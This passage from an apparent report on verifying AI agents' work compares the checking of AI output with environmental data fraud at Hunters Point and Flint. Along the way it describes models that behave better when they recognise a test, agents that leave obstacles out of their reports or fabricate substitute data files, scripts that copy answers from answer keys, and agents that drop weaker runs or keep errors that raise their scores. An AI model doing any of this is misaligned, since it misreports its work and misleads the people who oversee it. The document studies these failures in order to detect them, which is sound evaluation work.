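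A project could reduce the problem by keeping a file of real errors its reviewers have found and planting copies in later reports. The file would still lack the kinds of error that no reviewer has caught.

### Hiding the test in ordinary work

Some AI models show signs of recognising when someone is testing them. If a model works more carefully on tests than on routine tasks, its test score is better evidence of what it can do than of what it normally does. The same problem arises when a laboratory recognises a test sample and gives it to its best chemist.

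Most of these tests are barely disguised. The auditors in *DiscoveryAgent* were asked to find incorrect claims in the report, so they knew it contained some, whereas a checker in daily use does not know whether a report contains any.

One test of human checkers came closer to a double-blind sample. In NWQuantum's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, specialists with PhD-level training verified claims from AI-written reports in their own fields. The claims included a hidden set with known answers, and the specialists got 60.8 percent of these right without assistance. Such specialists often provide the answer key for AI benchmarks, so this poor result is a reason to prefer planted errors, whose answers do not depend on anyone's judgement.

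The state could do the same with a checker that reviews agents' reports on its monitoring wells. It would occasionally alter one number in a report, leave the format and instructions unchanged, and record whether the checker flags the error. The altered reports would have to be new each time, because a published set of answers can end up in the next model's training data.

Planting errors in real reports is also riskier than submitting a disguised water sample. No one will order a cleanup around the invented well at the depot, but an altered benzene figure in a real report could reach the project manager if the checker misses it and the tester forgets to change it back. It would be safer to alter a copy, send both versions through the checker under different report numbers, and mark the copy for deletion in a log that the checker cannot read.

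## Environmental data that passed review and misled: Hunters Point and Flint

Known-answer tests show how well a laboratory measures the samples it receives, but accurate measurements can still support a false conclusion. This happened at the Hunters Point shipyard in San Francisco, where workers sent the laboratory the wrong soil, and in Flint, Michigan, where officials left two lead results out of a calculation.

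### Clean soil in labelled bags

At the Hunters Point shipyard in San Francisco, the Navy decontaminated ships from atomic weapons tests and ran a radiation laboratory. The shipyard became a Superfund site in 1989, and the city planned to build housing on it. The Navy hired Tetra Tech EC, an environmental contractor, to find and remove radioactive soil. Technicians took soil samples from marked points in each "survey unit", a defined patch of ground. If any sample was too radioactive, the contractor had to clean the unit further and resample it until every sample passed.

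Justin Hubbard, who supervised a team of technicians, found a way around this in 2012. According to Hubbard's 2017 *Plea Agreement* with the U.S. Attorney's Office, it worked like this:

1. Hubbard drove a company truck to an area outside the survey unit and filled a five-gallon bucket with soil known to be clean.
2. In a trailer, Hubbard emptied the technicians' real samples out of their bags and refilled the bags from the bucket.
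3. The technicians' markings stayed on the bags, so each one still had its original sample number, date and time.
4. Hubbard put a bar code sticker on each outer bag. A copy of the sticker went on the custody form to identify where the soil came from.
5. Hubbard signed many of the forms, knowing that they were false.

On 31 May 2012, Hubbard did this for four survey units. In one of them, soil from the bucket replaced samples 28 to 47, twenty bags in all.

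A second supervisor, Stephen Rolfe, admitted ordering subordinates to do the same about twenty times in 2012, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office in *Radiation Control Technician Supervisors Sentenced* (2018). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the use of radioactive material, found that the same practice occurred in the shipyard's Parcel C between November 2011 and June 2012. The NRC wrote that the custody records there named the specified locations, although the soil came from areas that workers suspected were less contaminated.

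A reviewer who compared the bags with the forms would have found nothing wrong. The custody form recorded who held each bag, but nobody had independent evidence of what went into it. Most samples also had no GPS coordinates. Even a Stage 4 review would only have confirmed that the bags contained clean soil.

### What the samples showed together

The Navy noticed discrepancies in 2012 during a quality control review. *Contractor Submitted False Radiation Data at Hunters Point* (Nguyen, Wagner and Escamilla, 2014) made public an internal report from April 2014 in which the contractor admitted submitting false soil data. The contractor resampled the suspect units, and the new results from one building site were substantially higher. By 2016, the Navy had counted 386 anomalous samples among more than 25,000, according to *Faked Soil Samples Throw Hunters Point Shipyard Development into Disarray*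 (SF Magazine, 2016). That was about 1.5 percent, and the problem seemed to be contained.

In 2016, former technician Anthony Smith told NBC Bay Area that supervisors had ordered the swaps. Other former workers said that crews had moved their radiation detectors too quickly or held them too far from the ground. In response, the Navy combined the contractor's results in one database and reviewed more than 900,000 of them.

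Soil naturally contains radioactive elements, such as potassium-40, in proportions that depend on the rock it came from. In an invented example, 20 early samples from a trench contain between 6 and 14 picocuries (a small unit of radioactivity) of potassium-40 per gram, and 20 final samples contain between 2 and 3. Potassium-40 is not the contaminant, so none of the 40 results looks alarming alone, but the two groups are unlikely to be the same soil. The U.S. Navy's *Hunters Point Naval Shipyard Radiological Data Evaluation* (2018) describes statistical tests for such differences, along with "logic tests" of whether the results made sense.

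EPA (2017) and two California agencies reviewed the Navy's draft findings for Parcels B and G and looked for more patterns of this kind:

- Technicians had to take extra samples where their scans gave the highest readings. In a few trenches, those samples were less radioactive than the ones from other locations.
- In some trenches, readings that should have come from many different spots were nearly the same, as if someone had left the detector in one place.
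- Some results from the on-site and off-site laboratories differed more than tenfold.
- In Parcel B, the recorded weights of what should have been the same sample sometimes differed between the two laboratories.

The regulators wanted far more resampling than the Navy did:

| Area | Survey units | Navy's draft: resample | After the regulators' review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel B | 199 | 29 (15%) | 180 (90%) |
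| Parcel G | 202 | 98 (49%) | 196 (97%) |

The last column is not a rate of fraud. The U.S. Navy later explained that its percentages covered only signs of falsification, while the regulators also counted poor data quality. EPA also told its reviewers to assume the worst reasonable explanation for anything odd, and to treat a whole unit as suspect if any work there looked false. This approach was sensible for land where people would live, but it would greatly exaggerate the number of swapped samples.

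The *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2020) filed by Tetra Tech EC, the contractor, blames two "rogue" employees and calls EPA's review selective. It points out that neither man had admitted to falsifying anything in Parcel G, and that the Navy and EPA had earlier approved the parcel's data.

The earlier approval is weak evidence, because the agencies gave it before anyone had compared the results in this way. The complaint about selectivity deserves more attention, because extra checks, like extra analyses, raise more false alarms. Ten independent checks, each with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, would raise at least one warning in 40 percent of good units. Under EPA's guidelines, a single warning without signs of potential deliberate falsification called only for further review. EPA reserved its highest level of concern for units with such signs or with more than two or three warnings.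 In the same example, only about 1 percent of good units would have three or more. The real checks were not independent, but chance alone is unlikely to explain 97 percent.

The Navy had hoped to settle some doubts by reanalysing stored soil, but EPA refused to accept this as proof that the ground was clean. Some custody forms were missing, others were false, and former workers said that samples had spilled on the storage room floor. Reanalysing swapped soil would also only repeat the first result. EPA told the Navy to mark data "rejected" rather than delete them, even after proving them false, so that later reviewers could still study them.

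### Prison terms, settlements and more digging

Judge James Donato sentenced Hubbard and Rolfe to eight months in prison each, with fines of $10,000 and $2,000. The court documents establish no one else's guilt. The government's civil case alleged that the company itself had told technicians to swap soil. According to Peoples Gazette's *Tetra Tech to pay $57 million over falsifying soil test results* (2026), the government also alleged that the company had manipulated its database of building scans. The altered records showed one technician scanning different locations at the same time.

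Donato refused to approve a $57 million settlement of these claims in November 2025 but approved it in August 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge approves $57M Tetra Tech False Claims Act settlement* (2026). Seven former workers who had filed whistleblower complaints will share nearly $12 million of it. In 2025 the company had also agreed to pay $40 million under the Superfund law (Mission Local, 2026). *Judge Says Federal Law Protects Navy Contractor In Botched Hunters Point Shipyard* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Donato also ruled in August 2026 that the company was not liable for the economic losses of more than 300 homeowners.

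The Navy is now retesting the ground while independent contractors observe. In Parcel B, crews found an object containing radium. According to the U.S. Navy's *Final Summary Report Radiological Object Recovery Parcel B* (2024), this discovery requires completely re-excavating a group of trenches. The object does not prove that anyone falsified the earlier results there, because a survey done honestly can also miss objects. The cleanup may take another decade.

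### Two missing results in Flint

Flint's lead data could mislead without anyone swapping samples. In April 2014 the city began taking its drinking water from the Flint River without treating it to control corrosion, and lead from old pipes dissolved into the water. Under EPA's Lead and Copper Rule, a city has to test water from homes at high risk and calculate the 90th percentile of the results. If that value exceeds 15 parts per billion (ppb), the city has to warn residents and take further action against lead.

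For the first half of 2015, Flint had 71 results. Michigan's Department of Environmental Quality had the city leave out two of them, 104 ppb and 20 ppb. To find the 90th percentile, the rule sorts the results from lowest to highest and multiplies the number of results by 0.9 to get the position of the one that counts. For 71 results this gives 63.9, or the 64th. Removing high results moves that position down the list:

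| Results included | Number | Position | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71 | 64th | 18 ppb |
| All except the 104 | 70 | 63rd | 13 ppb |
| All except the 20 | 70 | 63rd | 13 ppb |
| All except both | 69 | 62nd | 11 ppb |

The city reported 11 ppb, below the action level. Leaving out either the 20 ppb or the 104 ppb result would have been enough to bring the reported value below that level, and both exclusions had the same effect. A percentile depends only on the order of the results, and both of these were above the cut-off, so the size of an excluded result does not show how much its exclusion matters.

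Only a reviewer who had the original list of 71 samples, or who asked what the city had left out, could have found the problem. The 69 remaining measurements could all be accurate, with correct labels and unbroken custody, so checking each one down to the instrument's graphs would not have revealed it. Counting the samples would not have helped either, because a city of Flint's size needed only 60.

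The state excluded one sample because it came from a business instead of a single-family home, and the 104 ppb sample because the home had a water filter. The federal rule does restrict sampling at both kinds of site. But a filter removes lead, so its presence is no reason to distrust a high result. The city had also not confirmed that all the remaining homes met the rule's criteria. Applying even a sound criterion only to unwelcome results biases the answer.

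The sampling instructions also biased the results by telling residents to run their taps the evening before, which can flush out lead. This could lower every result at once, so detecting it required outside evidence rather than comparisons among the results. Researchers from Virginia Tech tested several hundred homes and found a 90th percentile lead level of roughly 25 ppb, and a local paediatrician showed that more children had high levels of lead in their blood. Flint returned to Detroit's water in October 2015.

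The Flint Water Advisory Task Force, appointed by Michigan's governor, concluded in its *Final Report* (2016) that the state department had misapplied the federal rule. It found that, as a result, lead levels were under-reported and residents drank the water for months longer. No criminal trial established why officials had excluded the two results.

### Altered clocks and redrawn peaks

A laboratory can also falsify data after it receives the right sample. The EPA Office of Inspector General's 2006 review of drinking water laboratories found hundreds of weak points that EPA's oversight did not address. Two well-known kinds of fraud, altering analysis times and manipulating peaks, can escape review because reviewers usually start from the laboratory's own records.

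Suppose a laboratory has to test its instrument every 12 hours. It tests the instrument at 8 a.m. but runs the last sample at 9:30 p.m., an hour and a half too late. If an analyst sets the computer's clock back two hours before that run, the file is stamped 7:30 p.m. and the sample appears to meet the requirement. Changing the clock can also hide that a sample was analyzed after its holding time expired.

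Analysts can also make a failed check pass by altering a peak. The instrument's software draws a baseline under each peak and measures the area above it. Redrawing the baseline by hand is sometimes legitimate, because the software can misplace it when the signal is noisy. But suppose a calibration check contains 50 micrograms of benzene per litre and passes at any result up to 60. If the instrument gives 63, an analyst can raise the baseline enough to shave 5 percent off the peak, which lowers the result to 59.9. A Stage 3 recalculation from the shaved area will also give 59.9.

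The Inspector General recommended that EPA raise awareness of these weak points and build techniques for detecting fraud into routine oversight. States that had already adopted such techniques had found more problems, including fraud. Auditors can be trained to look for deception as well as mistakes, and can examine the instrument's electronic files instead of the printed summary. Those files may show that an analyst redrew the baseline only for checks that would otherwise have failed, or that run 43 is timestamped earlier than run 42. Disguised test samples and a way for employees to report misconduct also help, because a dishonest analyst controls most of the other evidence.

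### What to record and compare for an agent

An agent's workspace can contain a record that is complete but false, like the shipyard's bags. Suppose the fuel depot's monitoring data file is missing, and the agent creates a new `depot_wells.csv` with plausible values. The script reads that file, the hash matches, and every number in the report can be traced to a row. The agent does not have to lie in its log. The state would need its own hash of the original file to detect the substitution.

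Exclusions need their own log because a provenance record normally covers only the numbers that reach the report. For each result or group of results that the agent drops, the log should give the reason, whether the plan included that reason in advance, and whether the agent applied it to all the data. It should also give the main result with and without the dropped data. In Flint, the entry would have shown 11 ppb without the dropped samples and 18 ppb with them. The federal rule already required a written reason for invalidating a sample, but a reason alone does not show that the decision depends on the exclusion.

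The software that runs the agent can do part of this by counting the rows before and after each step. If 71 rows go in and 69 come out, the two missing rows need an explanation. Ordinary data cleaning can remove thousands of rows, so a person would review the removal rules and their effects, not every row.

Checks across the whole set of results could work for agents much as they did at Hunters Point. Suppose an agent reports that it tested a model on five fresh random samples of 1,000 items each, with accuracies of 84.1, 84.1, 84.2, 84.1 and 84.1 percent. Each result is believable on its own, but chance differences between samples should produce a standard deviation of about √(0.84 × 0.16 / 1,000), or 1.2 percentage points, and the standard deviation here is only 0.04 points. The agent may have invented the repeats, or it may have used the same sample five times because of a bug. In either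 case, a reviewer should look at the logs. Reviewers could also check for identical results from supposedly different runs, or for two runs that used the same processor at the same time.

These proposed checks would produce false alarms, as EPA's checks must have done. They would also miss an error that affects every result equally, such as the one caused by Flint's sampling instructions.

### Obstacles that go unmentioned

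An agent can also mislead by leaving out what went wrong. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI (2026) reported in November that its two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as intended. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce these omissions.

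An agent's report can mislead readers in a similar way to Flint's data. If the agent cannot open the records for the most contaminated well at the depot and reports the average of the others, that average may be correct for those wells but much too low for the whole site.

The cause may be quite different, though. Hubbard admitted knowing that the forms were false and that the Navy would rely on them. OpenAI's finding does not establish why the models left things out. Training may have rewarded reports that look finished, or a model may have lost track of the problem during a long task or judged it unimportant. Deliberate concealment is also possible. Instructions help, which suggests that reporting habits are part of the cause, but a model that was hiding a problem might also disclose it when asked directly.

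A reviewer can reject an average that leaves out a well without knowing the motive, which matters more for deciding what else to check. At Hunters Point, EPA looked for the names of people whom former workers had linked to falsification, and found such names on 23 of the 43 trench forms in Parcel G that the Navy had not marked for resampling. When an agent omits something without explanation, it makes more sense to check other tasks in which the same model ran into an obstacle. The software's log will often contain the "file not found" error, so a program can flag any such error that the agent left out of the report.

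## Correct numbers and wrong conclusions in 936 AI-run studies

An average that leaves out the most contaminated well can be correct and still be useless for deciding on a cleanup. Environmental regulators check for this kind of problem in the usability assessment, the final judgement of whether data can support a decision. A November 2026 study of 936 AI agents suggests that agents' work needs a similar step, because their conclusions were often unsound even when their numbers were right.

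### From acceptable results to a decision

At a Superfund site, much of this judgement falls to the risk assessor, who estimates the danger to people's health. EPA's *Guidance for Data Useability in Risk Assessment (Part A)* (1992) sets out six criteria for the assessor to work through in order:

| Criterion | What the assessor needs at a minimum |
|---|---|
| Reports | A site description, the sampling design, and each result with its qualifiers and detection limit |
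| Documentation | Records that link each result to a place |
| Data sources | For each area and each medium, such as soil or water, at least one test for a wide range of chemicals |
| Method and detection limit | A routine method that can detect concentrations well below the harmful level |
| Data review | A defined level of review for all the data |
| Data quality indicators | Estimates of how precise and accurate the sampling and the laboratory work were |

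The assessor marks each criterion as accepted, accepted with qualification, or rejected. If something falls short, the assessor can ask for missing records, request a new analysis or new samples, or calculate how much the problem could change the estimated risk. EPA advises concentrating on the samples that matter most to the assessment.

The assessor then considers what the data must show: which contaminants are present and at what levels, whether those levels are above background, and whether the investigators have found and adequately sampled every place and route of exposure.

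Two results with the same qualifier can lead to opposite judgements. The fuel depot's benzene results of 4.6 J and 6.6 J both had low spike recoveries, and EPA advises treating such results as lower limits. The 6.6 result therefore supports the conclusion that the water exceeds the action level of 5, but the 4.6 result cannot show that the water is below it.

A "not detected" result is useful only if the laboratory could have measured a concentration that matters. EPA recommends a detection limit of at most a fifth of the concentration of concern, which for benzene at the depot means 1 microgram per litre. The newer instrument's result of 1 U meets this recommendation, but the older result of 10 U does not, so the well could have contained 9 micrograms per litre undetected.

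When assessors compare a site with its background, EPA's recommended minimums allow up to a 20 percent chance of a false alarm but only a 10 percent chance of missing real contamination, because a miss can leave people exposed. Scientists often do the reverse, allowing 5 percent for false alarms and 20 percent for misses.

### Twelve weeks of research by agents

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 35 laboratories had agents do research for twelve weeks. Maier (2026) summarises the results in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. People chose the topics and provided computers and budgets, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models. The agents wrote 936 studies, mostly experiments on small open-weight language models. Their ledger recorded which output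 file each of 1.92 million numbers came from.

Agents also audited the studies by recomputing headline findings from the saved files, and they reproduced every claim they tested. Agents often reported failures, too. Only 22.6 percent of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis, and in the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication.

This kind of audit starts from the saved output, so it can confirm a number even if the experiment was faulty. At one point, agents plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which a service returns when it receives too many requests, and presented them as a "collapse" of a model's ability to improve itself. A ledger could link every point on such a plot to a real file without showing that the conclusion was wrong.

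### Null results as proof of no effect

Maier reports that the agents often misread null results, in which a test finds no statistically significant effect. In 68 percent of the 552 abstracts with null results, the agents treated them as proof that no effect existed.

A non-significant result does not show that an effect is zero, just as 10 U does not show that a sample contains no benzene. It means that the data would not be surprising if there were no effect. In a small study, the same data might also be unsurprising if there were a large effect.

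Human researchers make this mistake about as often. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles from ten journals. They estimate that 76 to 85 percent of psychology articles that discuss a non-significant finding misread it as evidence of no effect. Only 4 to 8 percent explicitly raise the possibility that the study missed a real effect. The estimate may be somewhat high because, when an article had several relevant statements, the coders chose the most revealing one, which was often the mistaken one.

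The closest comparison with the agents is an earlier study by Aczel and colleagues, which put the figure for psychology abstracts at 72 percent. But *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) breaks down the abstracts' negative statements. Only 23 percent claimed no effect in the wider population, while 48 percent reported no difference among the people studied. It is not clear whether the agents' 68 percent includes this milder wording. If it does, the agents were about as careless as psychologists, and they may have picked up the habit from published papers.

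### A correlation of 0.23

A confidence interval shows which effect sizes a null result has not ruled out. *When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) tested hypotheses about radiation that were generated by Kosmos, a research agent made by Edison Scientific. One was that the activity of the gene OGT in breast cancer cells predicts how strongly radiation suppresses a certain group of other genes. Across 16 cell lines, the correlation was only 0.23, and about a third of randomly chosen genes did at least as well.

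Nusrat and Nusrat do not give a confidence interval, but a standard approximation provides one. It converts the correlation r to a scale on which the errors are roughly normal:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3)

For r = 0.23 and n = 16, z is 0.234 and the standard error is 0.277. The 95 percent interval for z is 0.234 ± 1.96 × 0.277, or −0.309 to 0.778, which converts back to correlations from −0.30 to 0.65.

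The interval includes zero, so the result is not significant. It also includes 0.6, a strong correlation, so it would be wrong to conclude that "OGT has no effect". With 16 cell lines, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant at the 5 percent level, so the study would miss a true correlation of 0.5 about half the time. Researchers would need about 38 cell lines to detect a true correlation of 0.5 90 percent of the time, and about 113 to detect one of 0.3 as often.

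Nusrat and Nusrat carefully wrote that OGT did not meet their significance cutoff. They were less careful with another of Kosmos's hypotheses, that cells with more active DNA damage response genes react more strongly to radiation through the gene p53. They called it "refuted" based on a rank correlation of −0.40 in four cell lines.

Four cell lines are too few to refute Kosmos's claim. Four items have 24 possible orders, and two of those give a perfect correlation, one positive and one negative. Even a perfect correlation would therefore have an exact p-value of 2/24, or 8.3 percent, so no result could have been significant at the 5 percent level. The data did not support the claim, but the people checking the AI treated this as evidence against it, which is the same mistake the agents made.

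### Reading a paper and running its code

In the last week of the experiment, one laboratory founded a journal with AI referees. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. The referees read only the text, and Maier describes how they did on 16 flawed drafts and the corrected versions:

| Drafts | Referees raised the objection |
|---|---|
| 16 with the flaw | 11 |
| 16 corrected | 10 |

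An editor could therefore learn almost nothing from the objection about whether a draft still had the flaw. The corrected versions disclosed the limitation, and the referees objected to the disclosure. If editors acted on such reviews, authors would have a reason to hide weaknesses. Environmental reviewers would create the same incentive if they rejected every result marked J.

When the referees stopped work during a credit outage, the journal's agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. A program meant to verify answers looked them up in the answer key, a prompt contained the functions that the model was supposed to discover, and a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked test answers and withdrew the paper. Without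 the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7 percent to 64.6 percent, which was not statistically significant.

A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned the study's headline conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. The referees had found many real problems, but they could not reliably tell which ones would overturn a conclusion. Several criticisms can apply to one study, so the 77 may involve fewer than 77 studies.

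These results are compatible with the audits that reproduced every claim, because an audit repeats the agent's calculation, while a critic may ask for a different one. For example, if an agent compares its new method only with a weak alternative, an audit will confirm the improvement, even though it might disappear against a stronger alternative.

Running or reading code also helps when checking papers written by people. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. One paper claimed to test its model on 1,000 random divisions of the data, but an AI reviewer read the code and found 68 fixed divisions, one for each brain region.

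Looking up sources helps less consistently. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI reviewers on preprints with planted errors. The only system that always had to retrieve the cited papers caught 46.7 percent of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 26.7 percent. It caught 53.3 percent in machine learning, but three other systems did slightly better there.

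Review by reading is weak, which also casts doubt on one of the favourable findings about the 936 studies. Two of Google's Gemini models compared the text of the agents' papers with the text of 202 human preprints. They rated the agents about two points higher out of ten on how well the claims matched the evidence, which is hard to reconcile with so many misread null results. In a separate check, all 21 text-only AI judges the researchers tried failed a simple test involving scrambled text. The agents' overall advantage also came entirely from one laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results.

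### Kosmos and a later test on brain data

An evaluation of Kosmos had shown a similar gap between numbers and conclusions a year earlier. Kosmos analyses data and reads papers for up to 12 hours, and cites code or a publication for every statement in its reports. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, asked scientists to check 102 statements from three reports without showing them the code or papers that Kosmos had cited:

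| Type of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% |
| Published literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 57.9% |
| All | 79.4% |

The percentages imply that 11 of 19 interpretive statements were accurate. With so few statements, the true share could be between about 36 and 77 percent. Mitchener and colleagues, who developed Kosmos, suspect that it confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. Independent evaluators also found that it tended to make claims that were too strong.

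Newer models still have trouble with interpretation. *NIBench* (Zhong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra raw data on Alzheimer's disease and 36 claims from published studies. The agents had to decide whether the data supported each claim, contradicted it or left it undetermined. In all 18 runs, their code reproduced the numbers they reported and passed checks for data-processing errors. But each model agreed with the experts' conclusions in only 79 of 108 judgements (73 percent).

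Neither model ever called a claim contradicted when the experts considered it supported, or the reverse. All the disagreements were about whether the evidence was strong enough for a conclusion:

| Model | Too certain | Too cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 22 |

In one case, six of 36 people with two Alzheimer's-related proteins, amyloid and tau, developed dementia, compared with two of more than 340 people without them. GPT-6 Astra called the claim of faster progression undetermined in all three runs because so few people developed dementia. But its own confidence interval showed a higher risk, and the experts' conclusion held under all 16 analyses they tried.

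Claude Opus 5.5 made the opposite mistake. In every run, it concluded that an association was supported, although the association appeared in only 68 percent of the experts' resampled datasets. In one run, it based this conclusion on 94 percent of its alternative analyses being significant, even though its own confidence interval included zero. Those analyses all used the same participants, so their agreement could not make up for too small a sample.

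The percentages for Kosmos and these newer models come from different tests, so they do not measure how much agents have improved. But in both tests, the agents were better at producing numbers than at interpreting them.

### What to ask about an agent's conclusion

Tracing a number establishes where it came from, and recomputing it establishes that it follows from the data and code. A usability assessment would have to ask further questions. The ones below are a proposal, applied to an agent that tells the county there is no association between arsenic in wells and diabetes:

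| Question | What the county would check |
|---|---|
| Could the study have detected an effect large enough to matter? | Whether the confidence interval excludes the smallest increase in diabetes that would justify water filters |
| Do the data represent the people the decision affects? | Whether the records leave out residents who rarely see a doctor |
| Would another reasonable analysis lead to a different decision? | Whether the result survives other definitions of diabetes and other exclusions |
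| Does the agent's conclusion depend on the data? | Whether it changes when someone adds an artificial association to the records |
| Could a fault explain the result? | Whether missing arsenic tests went into the analysis as zeros |

A reviewer cannot tell from a single report what other analyses would have found. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents assigned different personas reached different and often opposite conclusions from the same data. Yet 86 percent of their reports passed an AI review of their methods, and 78 percent passed review by a majority of human experts. The paper recommends having agents run many plausible analyses to see where the reported result falls among them.

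An agent may already know the expected answer, so it matters whether its conclusion depends on the data. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes tests in which agents often kept their original answer when the evidence changed. Claude agents averaged 95 percent accuracy by the usual measure, but only 41 percent when the score also accounted for whether they had used the evidence.

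Someone who knows what decision a result will inform has to make the final judgement on whether it is usable, because a result can be usable for one purpose and not another. Suppose an agent correctly reports no trend in benzene at one of the depot's wells, and its analysis could have detected any change of 8 percent a year or more. The state can use this result if it would act only on a rise of 10 percent a year, but not if it needs to rule out a rise of 5 percent a year, which would increase the concentration by 63 percent in a decade.

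## How AI errors differ from laboratory and field errors

EPA's checks target the errors that technicians, sample bottles and instruments usually introduce. Their value for AI work depends on how similar agents' errors are to these.

### Mistakes that both make

AI agents make many of the same mistakes as people in laboratories and the field. An agent may report the comparison method's score as its own, just as a technician may swap two sample bottles. Agents also misreport counts and leave logs out of their workspaces, like people who copy numbers wrongly and lose custody forms. They drop their worse runs, just as officials in Flint dropped two high lead results.

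*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found familiar mistakes of this kind in one agent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers gave it data from a published analysis of 7,802 eyes treated for wet macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision, and one of three tasks: propose research questions, write an analysis plan and carry it out, or carry out a plan the researchers had written. The agent did each task three times in each of three modes (Chat, Code and Cowork), for a total of 27 runs. In the 18 runs that included an analysis, the researchers could compare the agent's numbers and code with those of the original study.

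One result was a hazard ratio measuring how strongly an eye's starting vision predicts whether it will reach good vision. Doctors usually state this ratio per five letters on an eye chart. The original value was 1.434, so eyes that started five letters better reached good vision at a 43 percent higher rate. Five runs instead reported the ratio per letter, as 1.075. The two results are nearly the same, because 1.075⁵ is about 1.44, but a doctor who expected the five-letter unit would think the effect was much weaker.

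The agent also corrected and reran a script that had crashed, but described only the second attempt in its summary.

### Gradual drift and sudden changes of method

A laboratory instrument's response usually changes slowly, as parts wear or get dirty. Suppose the depot's laboratory measures a benzene standard of 50 micrograms per litre before and after a batch of samples and gets 51 and then 54. If the drift was steady, the results in between are 2 to 8 percent too high. Both checks could still miss an intermittent fault, but they put bounds on the error from ordinary drift.

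Two checks do not limit an agent's error in the same way, because the agent may use a different method in between. When Wu and colleagues gave the agent their own plan, eight of the nine runs finished. The model, the data and the plan were the same each time, but the hazard ratios fell into two groups:

| Mode | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1.260 | 1.219 | 1.430 |
| Code | 1.264 | 1.436 | 1.430 |
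| Cowork | 1.433 | 1.261 | Failed |

Four of the eight runs gave results within 0.3 percent of the original 1.434, and the other four gave results 12 to 15 percent below it. The plan included an instruction to leave the number of eye injections out of the formula, and the reason for doing so. The agent included the number in all eight runs anyway. This mistake accounts for at least some of the low values, although the four nearly correct results came from runs with the same mistake.

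Suppose the second and third Code runs had been known-answer tests, and the first had been a real analysis run between them. The agent would have passed both tests, but in the real analysis it would have reported a rate 26 percent higher instead of 43 percent higher.

These differences arose without any change of model, and an update adds another source of variation. It can also improve a model in one respect and make it worse in another. OpenAI found that its newest models took fewer improper actions but left out more obstacles in two tests. A laboratory has to calibrate a new instrument before using it, but a company that replaces the model behind an online service may not tell users that they need to test it again.

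AI checkers can also change their verdicts for irrelevant reasons. *Tampered ML* (2026) showed models a machine-learning experiment next to a copy with a planted flaw, and asked which design was sounder. It presented each pair in both orders. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in 66 percent of presentations, but it was right in both orders for only 43 percent of the pairs. A pair with one right answer counts half towards the first figure and nothing towards the second, so the share of such pairs is twice the difference:

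2 × (66 − 43) = 46 percent

For nearly half of the pairs, the verdict therefore depended on which design came first. The strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, judged 78 to 79 percent of pairs correctly in both orders, and their verdict changed with the order for roughly 14 to 20 percent.

### The same mistake in many projects

Laboratory errors tend to cluster within batches. A wrong response factor affects every sample in its batch, but the next batch has its own calibration, and a different laboratory will probably make different mistakes. An AI agent, however, can make the same coding mistake wherever someone uses it.

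When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote its own plans in the clinical study, seven of the nine analyses included 5,794 eyes instead of 5,978. These seven included all six runs in Chat and Code, where the code used a strict inequality (such as "greater than") although the original study allowed equality ("at least"), so it left out 184 eyes exactly on the boundary. The model could recall the correct figure when asked about the original study in a separate session, but it did not detect the conflict during the analysis.

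A researcher who ran the Code version three times would have got 5,794 each time and might have taken the agreement as confirmation. The median time to good vision would not have raised suspicion either, since it was between 2.03 and 2.04 years in every completed run. Wu and colleagues recommend that plans state whether each limit includes the boundary. With their own detailed plan, seven of the eight completed runs had the right number of eyes.

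A repeated mistake matters more when someone combines many reports, because it does not average out. Suppose ten laboratories have independent biases with a standard deviation of 5 percent. If each laboratory supplies the same number of results, the bias of the overall average has a standard deviation of 5/√10, or about 1.6 percent. If one agent with a bias of 5 percent analyses all the data instead, the average is off by 5 percent, however many sites the data cover.

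The clinical study repeated tasks on one dataset, so it does not show how often a mistake recurs in unrelated projects. Two other sources offer some evidence that mistakes do recur. *I Asked ChatGPT to Analyze 3 Datasets* (Rosidi, 2026) reports the same mistakes with every dataset. *Exploring Robust Multi-Agent Workflows for Environmental Data Management* (Guan, Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions an agent that kept getting the same hierarchical relationship wrong in new sessions, even after people corrected it.

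A laboratory with a wrong formula in its software will also repeat the error for every client until somebody notices. But a single AI model may have far more users than any laboratory has clients, so its mistakes can spread further.

### Errors that make the result look better

Most honest laboratory errors do not consistently push results up or down. A dirty bottle raises the benzene result, and an air bubble lowers it. The chemist is not supposed to care which result the client wants, and has no reason to keep a mistake because it produces that result.

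Agents often keep whatever raises a score, including mistakes. Suppose an agent tries ten versions of a model whose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, and a mistake adds five points to one version's score. An agent that takes the highest score will pick the faulty version more than 99 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent if it chose at random.

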